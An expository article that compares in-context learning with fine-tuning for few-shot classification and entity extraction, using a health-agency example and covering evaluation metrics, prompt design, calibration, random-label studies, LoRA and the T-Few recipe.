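# In-Context Learning and Fine-Tuning for Few-Shot Classification and Extraction

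## The task: new categories and only a few labelled examples

In few-shot classification and extraction, a natural language processing system must sort texts into categories, or find things in texts, using only a handful of labelled examples of each category. Each category is called a label type, such as "refund request" for a customer's email or "virus" for a name in a medical report, and a task's label types make up its label set. A language model can learn new label types from a few examples in two ways. In-context learning places the examples in the model's input and leaves the model unchanged, while fine-tuning uses the examples to change the model. Fine-tuning was the usual method until GPT-3 made in-context learning common. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) tested GPT-3 on more than two dozen datasets without changing any of its 175 billion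 parameters.

A team at a health agency might want to find every disease and virus named in 4,000 news sentences but have only five labelled sentences for each type, ten in all. One of these might be "Cancer is a leading cause of death worldwide", with "Cancer" marked as a disease. The sentence and the two types come from *Learning In-context Learning for Named Entity Recognition* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2023).

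### Models, tasks and scores

A language model is a program that takes text and assigns a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. In an illustration from *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a model given "So long and thanks for" assigns 0.44 to "all" and 0.33 to "the". The model computes these probabilities using its parameters, the numbers set by training, which are collectively written θ in the formulas below. The text a user supplies is called the prompt.

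Classification means assigning a whole text one label from a fixed set. A language model can do this with next-word prediction alone. To classify the sentiment of "I like Jackie Chan", Jurafsky and Martin put the sentence in a prompt that ends just before the answer, then compare the probability of "positive" as the next word with that of "negative".

Extraction means finding the relevant pieces of a text and labelling them. The team's task is named entity recognition, where the pieces are names and the labels are types, such as disease and virus. The system has to decide where each name starts and stops, and the same name can belong to different types. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of "Washington", which may be a person, a sports team, a city or a government. One common design tags every word as the beginning of an entity, the inside of an entity or neither. Each type has its own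 beginning and inside tags, so n types take 2n + 1 tags, and disease and virus take five. A model that generates text can instead write its answers as text such as "COVID-19 is disease".

Accuracy, the share of answers that are right, works well when classes are about equally common but is misleading when one is much more common than the others. Jurafsky and Martin (2025) give the example of a million social media posts, of which 100 are about a particular pie company. A classifier that always answers "not about pie" is 99.99% accurate but finds none of the 100. Entity extraction has the same problem because most words in a text aren't part of any entity.

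Researchers therefore score extraction by precision (the share of predicted entities that are correct) and recall (the share of true entities that the system found). Suppose the team checks its system on a few held-out sentences and gets the following counts.

| Label type | True entities | Predicted entities | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| disease | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| virus | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| both together | 10 | 8 | 6 |

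Over both types, precision is 6/8 = 0.75 and recall is 6/10 = 0.60. Micro-F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, computed over all entities together:

F1 = 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / (0.75 + 0.60) = 0.67

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of precision and recall, so a system cannot score well by marking almost everything or almost nothing. Micro-F1 also gives more weight to common types. F1 is 0.91 for disease and 0.29 for virus, and their plain average, called macro-F1, is only 0.60. The separate scores are more useful to a team that cares mainly about viruses.

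Entity boundaries also affect the score. If the team marked "hepatitis B virus" and the system returned only "hepatitis B", exact matching counts two errors: a wrong prediction and a missed entity.

### Two routes from the same ten sentences

Call the labelled sentences D. Each pairs a text xᵢ with its correct answer yᵢ. For a new sentence x, in-context learning computes

p(y | D, x; θ), with θ fixed.

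In-context learning uses the probability of an answer y given the labelled examples and the new sentence, with the model's parameters fixed. Each labelled example in the prompt is called a demonstration, and the prompt may also include an instruction. The model scores every candidate answer given the demonstrations, and the candidate with the highest score becomes the prediction. Dong, Li and colleagues (2023) define the procedure in much the same way in *A Survey on In-context Learning*.

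Fine-tuning works in two stages. It first measures how badly the model does on D, using a loss:

L(θ) = −(1/n) Σ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ; θ)

Here n is the number of labelled examples. The loss is zero if the model gives every correct answer a probability of 1, and it grows as those probabilities fall. Training then lowers the loss by gradient updates. The gradient shows how the loss would respond to a small change in each parameter, and an update moves every parameter a short way in the direction that reduces the loss:

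θ ← θ − η ∇L(θ)

The learning rate η sets the length of the step. After enough steps the parameters have new values, θ′, and for each new sentence the model computes

p(y | x; θ′).

D has dropped out of this expression. Whatever the ten sentences contributed is now in θ′.

Jurafsky and Martin work through one update on a classifier with three parameters, all starting at 0. The parameters are a weight for the number of positive words in a review, a weight for the number of negative words, and a constant. The training example is a favourable review with three positive words and two negative ones, and the classifier initially gives "positive" a probability of 0.5. The gradient of the loss is (−1.5, −1.0, −0.5), so with a learning rate of η = 0.1 the parameters become 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05. The probability of the right answer rises to 0.67 and the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.40. But the weight on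 negative words has also risen, so the classifier now treats them as a sign of a favourable review, and only further examples can undo that. A fine-tuned language model has vastly more parameters and a much better starting point, but the same can happen when it is trained on five sentences per type.

For extraction, y is a list of entities instead of a single label. There are too many possible lists to score each one, so a generative model builds the list one word at a time, and the probability of the list is the product of the probabilities of its words. Both formulas are otherwise unchanged.

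Researchers use "few-shot" in different ways. Brown and colleagues use it for prompting with demonstrations, while Dong and colleagues reserve "few-shot learning" for methods that adapt parameters. Researchers also count examples differently. Chen and colleagues use "5-shot" to mean five examples per label type, which would describe the health team's data. Brown and colleagues count all the demonstrations in the prompt, which would make the same data 10-shot.

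### What the team stores, computes and redoes

To use in-context learning, the team writes one prompt that contains, in order, the instruction "Target types: disease; virus", the ten sentences, each followed by its entities, and the sentence to be labelled. If that last sentence mentions SARS-CoV-2 and COVID-19, the model should write that SARS-CoV-2 is a virus and COVID-19 is a disease.

The team has almost nothing to store beyond the model. In *Few-Shot Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning is Better and Cheaper than In-Context Learning*, Liu, Tam and colleagues (2022) estimate that 32 examples of 512 tokens each take about 66 kilobytes, and ten news sentences take far less. However, the model has to process the demonstrations again for every query. They estimate that k demonstrations multiply the computation by about k + 1, so labelling 4,000 sentences with ten demonstrations of ordinary length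 takes roughly as much computation as processing 44,000 sentences. Storing the model's intermediate results for the demonstrations can avoid much of this repetition, but it uses more memory.

To fine-tune, the team runs training once and keeps θ′. Each query then contains only the new sentence, and the training computation is spread over all 4,000. The storage needed depends on how much of the model the team trains. A model of 770 million parameters, the size of Chen and colleagues' main model, fills about 3 gigabytes at four bytes per parameter, and full fine-tuning produces another copy of that size for every label set. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small set of added or selected parameters and leaves the rest fixed; LoRA is the best-known method. Liu and colleagues note that such methods can match full fine-tuning while updating as little as 0.01% of the parameters. For this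 model, that would be 77,000 parameters, or about 0.3 megabytes.

Now the agency asks for a third type, symptom. With prompting, the team adds the word to the instruction and five more sentences to the demonstrations, and the next query covers all three types. Each query then takes about sixteen times as much computation as a bare sentence, up from eleven. With fine-tuning, the team has to train the model again before it can label symptoms. A model that tags words also needs seven output tags instead of five.

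Whether the team prompts or fine-tunes, it has to deal with missing labels in its old examples, which are easy to overlook. Some of the ten original sentences probably mention a fever or a cough that nobody marked, because symptom was not yet a type. Used unchanged, these sentences teach the model that a fever is not a symptom. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Typed Decisions for Entity, Relation, and Event Extraction*, handle this in training by recording, for each type and text, whether a missing label means the type is absent. If it may only mean that no annotator looked for the type, they leave that type out of the loss for that text. A plain demonstration in a prompt has no such setting, so a team that relies on prompting would have to relabel or replace its old sentences.

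### Three meanings of "new"

When they introduced GPT-3, Brown and colleagues left open whether a prompted model learns a task from scratch or recognises one from its training. The same doubt applies to any claim that a system handles new categories, and how serious it is depends largely on what is new about the categories.

When researchers say a label name was never seen in training, they usually mean that no labelled training example carried it, since any large collection of text contains words like "disease" and "virus". Even names that are new in this sense are less common than published scores suggest. Golde, Haller and colleagues (2024), in *Familiarity*, trained the same kind of entity extractor on five large, automatically labelled datasets and tested it on seven benchmarks meant to measure performance without any examples of the types. For some training sets, more than 80% of the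 test types had already occurred in training, and those types generally scored higher than the unseen ones. Scores also tended to rise with frequency, by roughly 0.04 to 0.08 in F1 for each tenfold increase in a type's training mentions. Deleting matching names from the training data is not enough to make the test types new, because "corporation" in one dataset may be "organization" in another. While training their model to use demonstrations, Chen and colleagues replaced most type names with numbered placeholders so that the model had to rely on the examples.

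A familiar concept under a new definition is a different problem, and probably a more common one in practice. In one of Chen and colleagues' sample prompts, "disease" is the only target type, and the expected answer for "HIV is spread by three main routes" labels HIV as a disease, although it is a virus. The health team, with both types on its list, would presumably want it labelled as a virus. A model that relied on the usual meaning of "disease" could therefore be right for one user and wrong for the other. *GoLLIE* (2023), which presents an extraction model trained to follow written annotation guidelines, warns more generally that even where a test label also occurs in the training data, the guidelines behind it may differ considerably. One of its test sets, on artificial intelligence, has both "Person" and "Researcher" as labels, so a model that has learned to label every human being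 as a person has to learn a narrower rule there.

The label and its definition can also stay the same while the texts come from a new domain, as when the team moves from news reports to doctors' notes full of abbreviations. Test data are in-distribution if they come from the same source as the examples, and out-of-distribution if they don't. Wang and colleagues tested extractors on 15 entity benchmarks, without training their own model on labelled examples from any of them. One benchmark of scientific text, SciER, has an additional, out-of-distribution test set. Their model's micro-F1 (out of 100) was 70.9 on the ordinary test set and 67.2 on the out-of-distribution one, while the *GoLLIE* model's fell from 54.6 to 32.8.

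### The proposed trade-off

After their own model scored higher fine-tuned than prompted, Chen and colleagues suggested that the reason might be a "generalisation-specialisation trade-off". Under this hypothesis, a model that must handle any label type will do worse on a given label set than the same model with its parameters fitted to that set, but the fitted model will be less able to handle label types outside the set.

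A higher score for fine-tuning on the team's two types would support only half of this claim. Testing the other half would require giving the fine-tuned model a different label set and seeing what it had lost.

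## Setting up in-context learning, and how it goes wrong

The health team needs a good prompt before it can compare prompting with fine-tuning, and small choices in the prompt can greatly affect accuracy. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) changed one GPT-3 model's accuracy on film reviews from 54.3% to 93.4% just by reordering four demonstrations. The team has to decide how to describe the labels, which demonstrations to use and in what order, what an answer should look like, and how to turn the model's output into a prediction.

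### Describing the labels and choosing demonstrations

The instruction lists the labels and should also define any whose names could mislead. In *BCL*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2026) have a language model propose subcategories for each label, such as "athlete" for "Person", then test them on labelled data and keep the most useful. They report improvements of up to 30% over existing approaches. The health team could write similar notes by hand, such as "virus: any named virus or strain, including HIV" and "disease: an illness, not the organism that causes it".

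A team with only ten labelled sentences will probably use them all as demonstrations. With a larger pool, it can choose at random, which is simplest, or retrieve the sentences most similar to each new one. *Large Language Models are Demonstration Pre-Selectors for Themselves* (2025) compares random selection with selection for similarity or diversity. The scores below are for Gemma-2, an open model with 2 billion parameters, using five demonstrations from the full training set.

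| Task | Random | Similar | Diverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subjective or objective sentence (SUBJ) | 68.0 | 91.5 | 84.2 |
| Sentiment of film reviews (SST-2) | 70.2 | 80.5 | 80.6 |
| Grammatical or ungrammatical sentence (CoLA) | 46.5 | 67.2 | 65.6 |

Retrieval has a cost, since each query now has its own demonstrations and the team can't reuse stored results for one fixed set.

Similar sentences also tend to share a label, and using only one label in the demonstrations can greatly reduce accuracy. *In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) tested six base models (models trained only to predict text) with 0.8 to 8 billion parameters. Each prompt had eight short descriptions, all labelled "cat", followed by a description of a dog. Accuracy was 0% to 12%, compared with 51% to 86% when the demonstrations used both labels equally. In a test with four labels, three models recognised 1%, 44% and 46% of the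 dogs when no demonstration was labelled "dog", compared with 78% to 92% when all four labels appeared.

Using the same number of demonstrations for each label avoids this. The team can still use retrieval by taking the nearest few sentences for each label. By the same reasoning, the team could include a sentence that mentions no disease or virus in the extraction prompt, so that the demonstrations also show an empty answer.

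### Order and position

Zhao and colleagues attribute much of the effect of example order to recency bias, a tendency to repeat answers from near the end of the prompt. When three positive reviews came first and a negative one last, the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 answered "Negative" nearly 90% of the time.

Order still matters in newer models, though usually less. *Order Matters* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 open models and GPT-5-nano on ten sets of demonstrations per task, with each set in ten orders. On average, accuracy had a standard deviation of 2.0 points across orders and 2.3 points across sets. If scores follow a bell curve, a standard deviation of 2.0 points means a gap of about 6 points between the best and worst of ten orders. GPT-5-nano was more sensitive to the order of demonstrations (2.3) than to the choice of them (2.0).

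For classification, Li and colleagues got over 98% of the best order's accuracy by trying 16 to 32 orders of the prompt examples on separate labelled data. But they needed about 250 labelled examples to choose reliably, and the advantage disappeared when they swapped the best orders between two mathematics datasets. A team with 250 spare labelled sentences has enough data that it might do better to train on them.

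With a chat model, the team also has to decide where to put the block of demonstrations. Cobbina and Zhou (2025), in *Where to show Demos in Your Prompt*, tested ten open models with the same block of five demonstrations at different positions in the prompt. Accuracy was generally highest and most stable with the block at the start of the system prompt, which holds the standing instructions. Placing it after the query was usually worst. On news topic classification, moving the block changed up to 45.5% of a 1.5-billion-parameter model's answers. Larger models were mostly steadier, but the best position varied between models and tasks.

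To test for this kind of instability, the team can measure what Cobbina and Zhou call prediction change, the fraction of queries whose answers change. This requires no correct labels, so the team can run a few hundred of its 4,000 unlabelled sentences under several random orders. Prediction change also includes changes that don't affect accuracy. If a new order corrects 10 answers in 100 and spoils 10 others, accuracy stays the same but prediction change is 20%. When many answers change, the team can take a majority vote over several orders, though this requires several times as much computation.

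### Output format and invalid labels

Every demonstration should write its answer in exactly the form the team wants back, including the form for "nothing found", because models readily copy this form. When Liu changed the labels in a sentiment task to "very positive" and "very negative", the probability that an answer would begin with "very" rose from under 0.001 to between 0.74 and 0.98.

For classification, scoring each label name by the probability the model assigns it always gives a valid label, but this requires access to those probabilities, which some commercial services don't provide. Names of different lengths are also hard to compare fairly, because a name's probability tends to shrink as the name gets longer. Short names of similar length reduce the problem.

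Alternatively, the model can write its own answer, which may be a synonym, a comment or a label from outside the set. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, Krishna Kumar (2025) found that 12.9% of the answers the open model LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct gave without demonstrations on the news-topic dataset AG News matched no label. Krishna Kumar excludes these answers and reports 76.0% accuracy. Counting them as errors would give about 66%. A team comparing published scores should check how each one treats unmatched answers.

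Constrained decoding prevents invalid labels by allowing, at each step, only tokens that can continue a permitted answer. In extraction, it can restrict entity types to the label set and entity names to words from the sentence. However, it can hide a failure. If the only labels are disease and virus, a model that would have written "bacterium" has to choose one of them. The team should run the prompt once without the constraint and count the invalid answers. If the same invalid label keeps appearing, the label set may be missing a type.

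### Bias towards some labels, and how calibration corrects it

A biased prompt makes the model predict one label too often, whatever the text. Zhao and colleagues identified two causes besides recency. GPT-3 favoured labels that were frequent in the prompt and label names that were common in its training text. On DBPedia, which has equal numbers of examples from 14 topics, GPT-3 predicted "book" 11 times as often as "artist".

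The bias shows up when the shares of predicted labels are far from those in a labelled sample. Zhao and colleagues also propose a test that needs no labelled data, in which they replace the query with a content-free input, such as "N/A", and look at the label probabilities. One of their sentiment prompts, with one negative and one positive demonstration, gave "N/A" a 61.8% probability of being positive, where an unbiased prompt would give 50%.

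Their correction, contextual calibration, divides each label's probability by the probability the same label received for the empty input. Suppose that a new review gets 0.58 for positive and 0.42 for negative:

positive: 0.58 / 0.618 = 0.94

negative: 0.42 / 0.382 = 1.10

The prediction changes from positive to negative. Rescaled to add up to 1, the scores are 0.46 for positive and 0.54 for negative. With two labels, this adjustment is the same as raising the threshold for "positive" from 0.5 to 0.618.

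Zhao and colleagues averaged over three empty inputs. With four demonstrations, calibration raised the largest GPT-3's accuracy on AG News from 61.0% to 85.9%. With eight demonstrations, it did not change the same model's accuracy on film reviews, which was already 95.6%. For extraction, they adjusted only the first token of the answer. With one demonstration, this raised a 13-billion-parameter model's score for finding film directors' names from 58.6% to 72.8%, but with eight it made no difference.

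With two labels, calibration only moves a threshold, so it can't help when the prompt leads the model to give positive and negative texts the same scores. The empty input may not be neutral. *Batch Calibration* (2023) describes a task where the model judges whether a sentence answers a question. When "N/A" replaces both the question and the sentence, they match word for word, and the model leans towards "entailment". In Liu's cat-and-dog task, calibration still left a gap of 40 percentage points between prompts with one label and prompts with both.

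### The random-label experiment

A model can also give good answers while making little use of the demonstrations in its prompt. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*. They gave models 16 demonstrations in total, with either correct labels or labels drawn at random from the label set, and also tested each model with no demonstrations.

Min and colleagues used 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets and six language models, from 774 million parameters to GPT-3's 175 billion. They tested the two largest models on only six of the datasets. They count 12 models in total because they used each one with both a "direct" method, which scores the label given the text, and a "channel" method, which scores the text given the label.

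Random labels lowered scores by only 0 to 5 points for nearly all models, with an average drop of 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice. Even when every label was wrong, demonstrations kept 92% to 100% of their benefit in three of four further tests. In the fourth, the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J lost nearly 10 points on classification but still did better than with no demonstrations.

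Other parts of the demonstrations mattered more. Replacing the texts with unrelated sentences from a news corpus lowered scores by 3 to 16 points in most of the set-ups tested. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered the scores of direct models by 5 to 16 points. Removing either the texts or the labels left scores close to, or below, those with no demonstrations. Min and colleagues concluded that the demonstrations mainly showed the model what kind of text to expect, which labels were possible and how to format an answer. The model had already learned to link texts to labels in its original training, and the prompt only helped it identify the task.

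The result has limits, some of which they point out. Several direct models did little better than guessing on many of the classification datasets even with correct labels, so their accuracy had little room to fall. There were also exceptions to the averages, such as a drop of nearly 14 points for GPT-J on a dataset of financial news. And when a task has only two possible labels, replacing labels at random leaves about half of them correct.

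### Replies to the experiment

Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, repeated the experiment with open models of up to 70 billion parameters. They measured the probability of the correct label as well as accuracy, because the probability can fall a long way before the prediction changes. In their largest model, LLaMa-2-70B, random labels made predictions worse on all nine tasks. On AG News, the average log probability of the correct label fell by 0.80, so the probability was typically less than half its previous value.

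They suggest that Min and colleagues saw so little effect partly because they did not look at probabilities and always used 16 demonstrations in the main experiment, although random labels do more damage in longer prompts. Min and colleagues also tested only one model above 20 billion parameters, and larger models react more strongly to random labels. Accuracy on some of their tasks may have been too close to chance for the labels to matter.

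Kossen and colleagues also built a task that no model could have seen in training. They took private messages between two of the paper's authors and had models classify each one by writer. All but one of the models did better than chance, so those models must have learned something about the two writers' styles from the prompt. This is probably the clearest evidence that models can learn a new category from demonstrations.

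Flipping the labels in demonstrations tests whether the demonstrations can override a label's usual meaning. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023), researchers at Google swapped labels such as "positive" and "negative" in every demonstration, using 16 demonstrations per class, but scored answers against the original labels. A model that followed the demonstrations perfectly would so score close to zero. Accuracy for text-davinci-002, a large OpenAI model of the time, fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, while small models hardly changed their answers. Accuracy for the original GPT-3 models did not fall below chance.

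The Google team also replaced the labels with "foo" and "bar", which are unrelated to the task. Small models lost much of their accuracy, but large ones lost little. Instruction tuning (further training on tasks phrased as instructions) improved performance with these labels, but it also made models less likely to follow flipped labels.

Kossen and colleagues dispute the sharp line between small and large models. In their tests, smaller models also shifted towards flipped labels, but even large models remained less certain with flipped labels than with normal ones, and more demonstrations did not eliminate this difference. Telling the models about the flip helped only at first. Models learned arbitrary labels such as "A" and "B" faster than flipped labels, but more slowly than normal ones.

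### Tests on newer models

Krishna Kumar tested eight open models of 1 to 12 billion parameters with flipped labels and concluded that the models cannot override a label's meaning. The main evidence is a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero. But this rate counts answers that match both the true label and its flipped version, which is impossible, so it would be zero for any model.

The ordinary scores are more informative. On film reviews, LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct was right 90.4% of the time without demonstrations, so under 10% of its answers matched the flipped labels. With eight flipped demonstrations, 52.6% matched. The demonstrations had a large effect, but not enough to teach the reversed task. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports that even models of about 1.3 billion parameters improve on flipped tasks as demonstrations are added, which is consistent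 with partial learning.

Liu (2026) repeated the random-label test on a task with four animal labels. Accuracy was 45% to 73% with random labels, compared with 78% to 92% with correct, balanced labels. The probability Qwen3-8B assigned to the correct answer fell from 0.82 to 0.31. Liu describes random labels as doing little harm, but these losses are substantial, and they support Kossen and colleagues' case for looking at probabilities.

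In another test, Liu labelled the demonstrations with a mixture of five nonsense words. The models put 42% to 67% of their probability on those words and less than 0.2% on the sensible answer, "dog". So the labels in a prompt can very strongly affect which answers a model is likely to give, even when they provide no basis for choosing between those answers.

None of these newer experiments covers a leading commercial model of 2026. The earlier results suggest that larger models will make more use of the labels. *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* (2024) argues from theory that larger models also pick up more features of the prompt, which makes them more easily distracted by noise. A mislabelled demonstration may therefore do more harm in a better model.

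### What this means for new label types

*What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (Pan, Gao and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two effects of demonstrations. They can help the model identify a task it already knows (task recognition) or teach it a new link between texts and labels (task learning). Pan and colleagues found that recognition alone gave reasonable scores but did not improve with larger models or more demonstrations, whereas task learning improved with both.

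In the health team's case, the model already knows the words "disease" and "virus", so the prompt may only have to point it to a task it already knows. A few demonstrations to show the format could be enough, and one wrong label among them might not matter much. But a good score would not mean that the same model could learn any type from five examples.

If the agency instead wants to find "group 4 events", a category from its own handbook, the model can infer almost nothing from the name. It has to learn the category from the demonstrations and any written definition, so correct labels and well-chosen borderline cases matter much more. Kossen and colleagues' author-identification task shows that a model can learn this way, but Min and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may be necessary for tasks a model has not already learned.

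A familiar name with an unusual definition can be even harder, because the usual meaning conflicts with the demonstrations. If "disease" must exclude chronic conditions, for example, a model may keep labelling diabetes as a disease. The team should state the exception in the instruction and include demonstrations of it. It could also try a neutral label name, since models learned arbitrary labels faster than flipped ones, though none of these studies tested this remedy on a partly changed definition.

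### Checking whether the demonstrations are being used

These tests need held-out labelled sentences. With 100 of them, an accuracy of 80% has a standard error of 4 points. The team should therefore repeat each test with several sets or orders of demonstrations and, if possible, compare probabilities as well as scores.

- **Remove the demonstrations** and keep the instruction. If the score hardly changes, they are adding little.
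- **Give the demonstrations wrong labels.** In extraction, swap the types and leave the names in place. If neither the score nor the probability of the right answer falls, the model is probably relying on what it already knew.
- **Replace the label names** with "foo" and "bar" throughout the prompt, and take out any definitions. A score above chance means that the model can learn the categories from the demonstrations.
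- **Test the exceptions separately**, such as diabetes under the narrower definition of "disease". The demonstrations should improve these answers in particular.
- **Put the query among the demonstrations**, with its label, as in *Humans Hallucinate Too* (2025). If the model fails to repeat even a correct label for the same sentence, it is making poor use of the prompt.

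## Fine-tuning on a few examples, and what it costs

Fine-tuning avoids the problem of ordering demonstrations, but a team has to choose a model it can train, the form of the answers, which parameters to change and how long to train. With ten labelled sentences, it has almost no data left to check those choices.

### Which models a team can fine-tune

Anyone with suitable hardware can fine-tune an open-weight model, meaning one whose developer has published its parameters. Teams without the hardware can rent it. Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models* describes a hosted service for models such as Llama 3.1 that offers both full fine-tuning and LoRA.

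Fine-tuning access is more limited for closed models, and OpenAI is ending it. It closed self-serve fine-tuning to new organisations on May 7, 2026. Since July 2, it has refused training jobs from organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days, and from January 6, 2027 it will accept no new jobs. Existing fine-tuned models will stop working when OpenAI retires their base models, which it will do for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on January 14, 2027.

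Other companies still offer fine-tuning. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* uses Gemini 3.5 Flash as an example, and AWS lists Amazon's Nova 2 Lite and Anthropic's much older Claude 3 Haiku among the models its customers can tune. A team may therefore have to choose between prompting a strong model and tuning a weaker one.

Google Cloud recommends starting with a prompt, and considers fine-tuning most effective with about 100 examples or more. The health team has ten sentences, and most of the experiments below used 16 to 150 examples per task, so they are only a rough guide to how well fine-tuning would work for the team.

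### A new output layer or the model's own words

The last layer of a language model, called its head, turns the model's internal numbers into a score for every token. In the older style of fine-tuning, the team replaces this layer with a classification head that has one output per label. The new weights start at random values. If the model represents each token by 4,096 numbers, a head for the five disease and virus tags has 20,480 new weights, which the team has to train on ten sentences.

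Pattern-based fine-tuning keeps the model's existing head. A pattern turns each example into text that ends where the answer should go, and a verbaliser assigns a word to each label. *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning* (Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues, 2023) gives an example for natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. The pattern puts "Question:" between the two sentences and "Yes or No?" after them, and the verbaliser uses "Yes" for a sentence that follows and "No" for one that doesn't. Training raises the probability of the right word. The model can already predict to some extent when "Yes" is right, so the examples only have to improve that ability.

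Mosbach and colleagues compared the two approaches on 16 examples from RTE, a small inference dataset, using open models with 125 million to 30 billion parameters. Pattern-based fine-tuning did better overall. They used test scores to pick the best checkpoint from each training run, so the results are somewhat optimistic for both. They also note that earlier studies found no advantage for patterns when examples are plentiful.

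In extraction, a tagging model needs a new head, whereas a model that writes its answer as text, such as "COVID-19 is disease", uses its existing one. This is a reason to prefer written answers when labels are scarce.

### All parameters or a small set

Full fine-tuning changes every parameter. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, leaves each original weight matrix W as it is and adds a correction:

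W′ = W + BA

B is a tall, narrow matrix and A a short, wide one. Their shared dimension, the rank, sets how many numbers the team trains. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it contains 16.8 million numbers, while B and A at rank 4 together contain 32,768, or 0.2% as many. After training, the team can add BA to W, so the tuned model runs as fast as the original. Google Cloud offers a similar setting called "adapter size" and warns that larger adapters need more data and longer training.

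With few examples, LoRA seems to reduce accuracy little or not at all compared with full fine-tuning. Mosbach and colleagues found that it performed very similarly to training all parameters on their 16 examples. In *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation*, Bornschein, Lyle and colleagues (2025) tested a 9-billion-parameter model on 23 reasoning tasks. With 30 examples, LoRA averaged 59.1% and full fine-tuning averaged 52.8%. With 150 examples, the two were level.

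Some other parameter-efficient methods do much worse. Liu and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter model on 11 test sets. Full fine-tuning averaged 63.3% and LoRA 62.8%. Prompt tuning, which trains vectors placed before the input text, averaged only 47.7% with 100 vectors. Earlier researchers had reported good results with prompt tuning, and Liu and colleagues suspect that the training was unstable.

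### Learning rate and length of training

The best learning rate depends on which parameters the team trains. Liu and colleagues used 0.0003 for full fine-tuning and 0.003 for LoRA. Mosbach and colleagues fully fine-tuned a different family of models at 0.00001, one-thirtieth of Liu and colleagues' full fine-tuning rate. A rate copied from another model or method may be far too high or too low. Many recipes raise the rate gradually at the start; Mosbach and colleagues did so over the first 10% of training.

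An epoch is one pass through all the training examples. Mosbach and colleagues trained for 40 epochs, while Bornschein and colleagues tried between 1 and 15. Recipes that fix the number of updates instead can repeat the examples far more often. For instance, 1,000 updates of eight examples each would go through the health team's ten sentences 800 times.

On a hosted service, the team has fewer choices. Google Cloud advises customers to keep the default settings for the first run, and to lower the learning rate if the model overfits. In its guide for older Gemini models, Google Cloud recommends turning off the model's written reasoning after tuning, or minimizing it, because the training examples contain only answers. In the same guide, it warns that constrained decoding can lower a tuned model's quality, since training doesn't use it. A team that needed constrained decoding when prompting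 the untuned model should try the tuned model without it.

### T-Few: the same settings for every task

In 2022, Liu and colleagues introduced T-Few, a recipe that made fine-tuning competitive with prompting when labels are scarce. It starts from T0, an 11-billion-parameter model built by fine-tuning an earlier model, T5, on a large mixture of datasets written as prompts, which is called multitask training.

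T-Few then trains a small set of new parameters by a method called (IA)³. In the attention layers of a language model, each token has a query, a key and a value, all lists of numbers. The model compares one token's query with the other tokens' keys to decide how much weight to give each of their values. A feed-forward network then processes the result. (IA)³ adds three learned vectors, l_k, l_v and l_ff, to these calculations:

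softmax( Q (l_k ⊙ Kᵀ) / √d_k ) (l_v ⊙ V)

(l_ff ⊙ γ(W₁x)) W₂

Q, K and V contain the queries, keys and values, and d_k is the length of a key. W₁ and W₂ are the weights of the feed-forward network, and γ is the function it applies between them. The symbol ⊙ means element-by-element multiplication. For example, multiplying the internal values (2, −1, 0.5) by the learned vector (1.5, 1, 0) gives (3, −1, 0). Every entry of the learned vectors starts at 1, so the model initially behaves exactly as before.

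For T0, these vectors contain about a million numbers and fill 4.2 megabytes. A server can process texts for several label sets in the same batch by applying to each text the vectors for its label set. If the team has only one label set, it can multiply the vectors into the model's weights, which removes the extra step of applying them to each text.

Training minimises the sum of three losses. The first is the ordinary language-modelling loss, averaged over the T tokens of the correct answer y:

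L_LM = −(1/T) Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, earlier tokens of y)

The second, the unlikelihood loss, penalises probability on the tokens of wrong answers:

L_UL = −(average over all tokens ŷₜ of all wrong answers) log(1 − p(ŷₜ | x, earlier tokens of ŷ))

A wrong token with a probability of 0.5 contributes 0.69 to this average, and one with a probability of 0.1 contributes only 0.11.

The third loss corrects for the length of label names. Let β(y) be the average log probability per token of an answer. Then

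L_LN = −log [ exp β(y) / (exp β(y) + Σ exp β(ŷ)) ],

where the sum covers the wrong answers. Suppose the correct answer has three tokens with an average log probability of −0.5, and the only wrong answer has one token with −1.0. The whole correct answer has a probability of 0.22, against 0.37 for the wrong one, so ranking by probability would choose the wrong label. The averages favour the correct answer, with a share of 0.62, and L_LN is 0.47. Training raises that share further.

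Liu and colleagues first trained the new vectors on T0's own multitask mixture for 100,000 steps. For each new task, they then trained for 1,000 steps with eight examples per step, using a learning rate that rose to 0.003 and then declined steadily. They used the same settings for every task, so they needed no validation data.

Removing the second and third losses lowered average accuracy from 72.4% to 68.3%. A third of that drop came from one dataset, HellaSwag, where the model chooses the most plausible continuation of a text. Also removing the preliminary training of the vectors raised the average to 69.7%, so differences of a point or two between versions of the recipe may be noise.

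### How much of T-Few's lead came from fine-tuning

Liu and colleagues compared T-Few with prompted models on nine datasets excluded from T0's multitask training, using a total of 20 to 70 labelled examples per dataset.

| Model | Parameters | Use of the examples | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-Few | 11 billion | fine-tuning | 72.4% |
| T0 | 11 billion | none | 66.9% |
| T5+LM | 11 billion | in the prompt | 49.6% |
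| GPT-3 | 13 billion | in the prompt | 60.3% |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | in the prompt | 66.6% |

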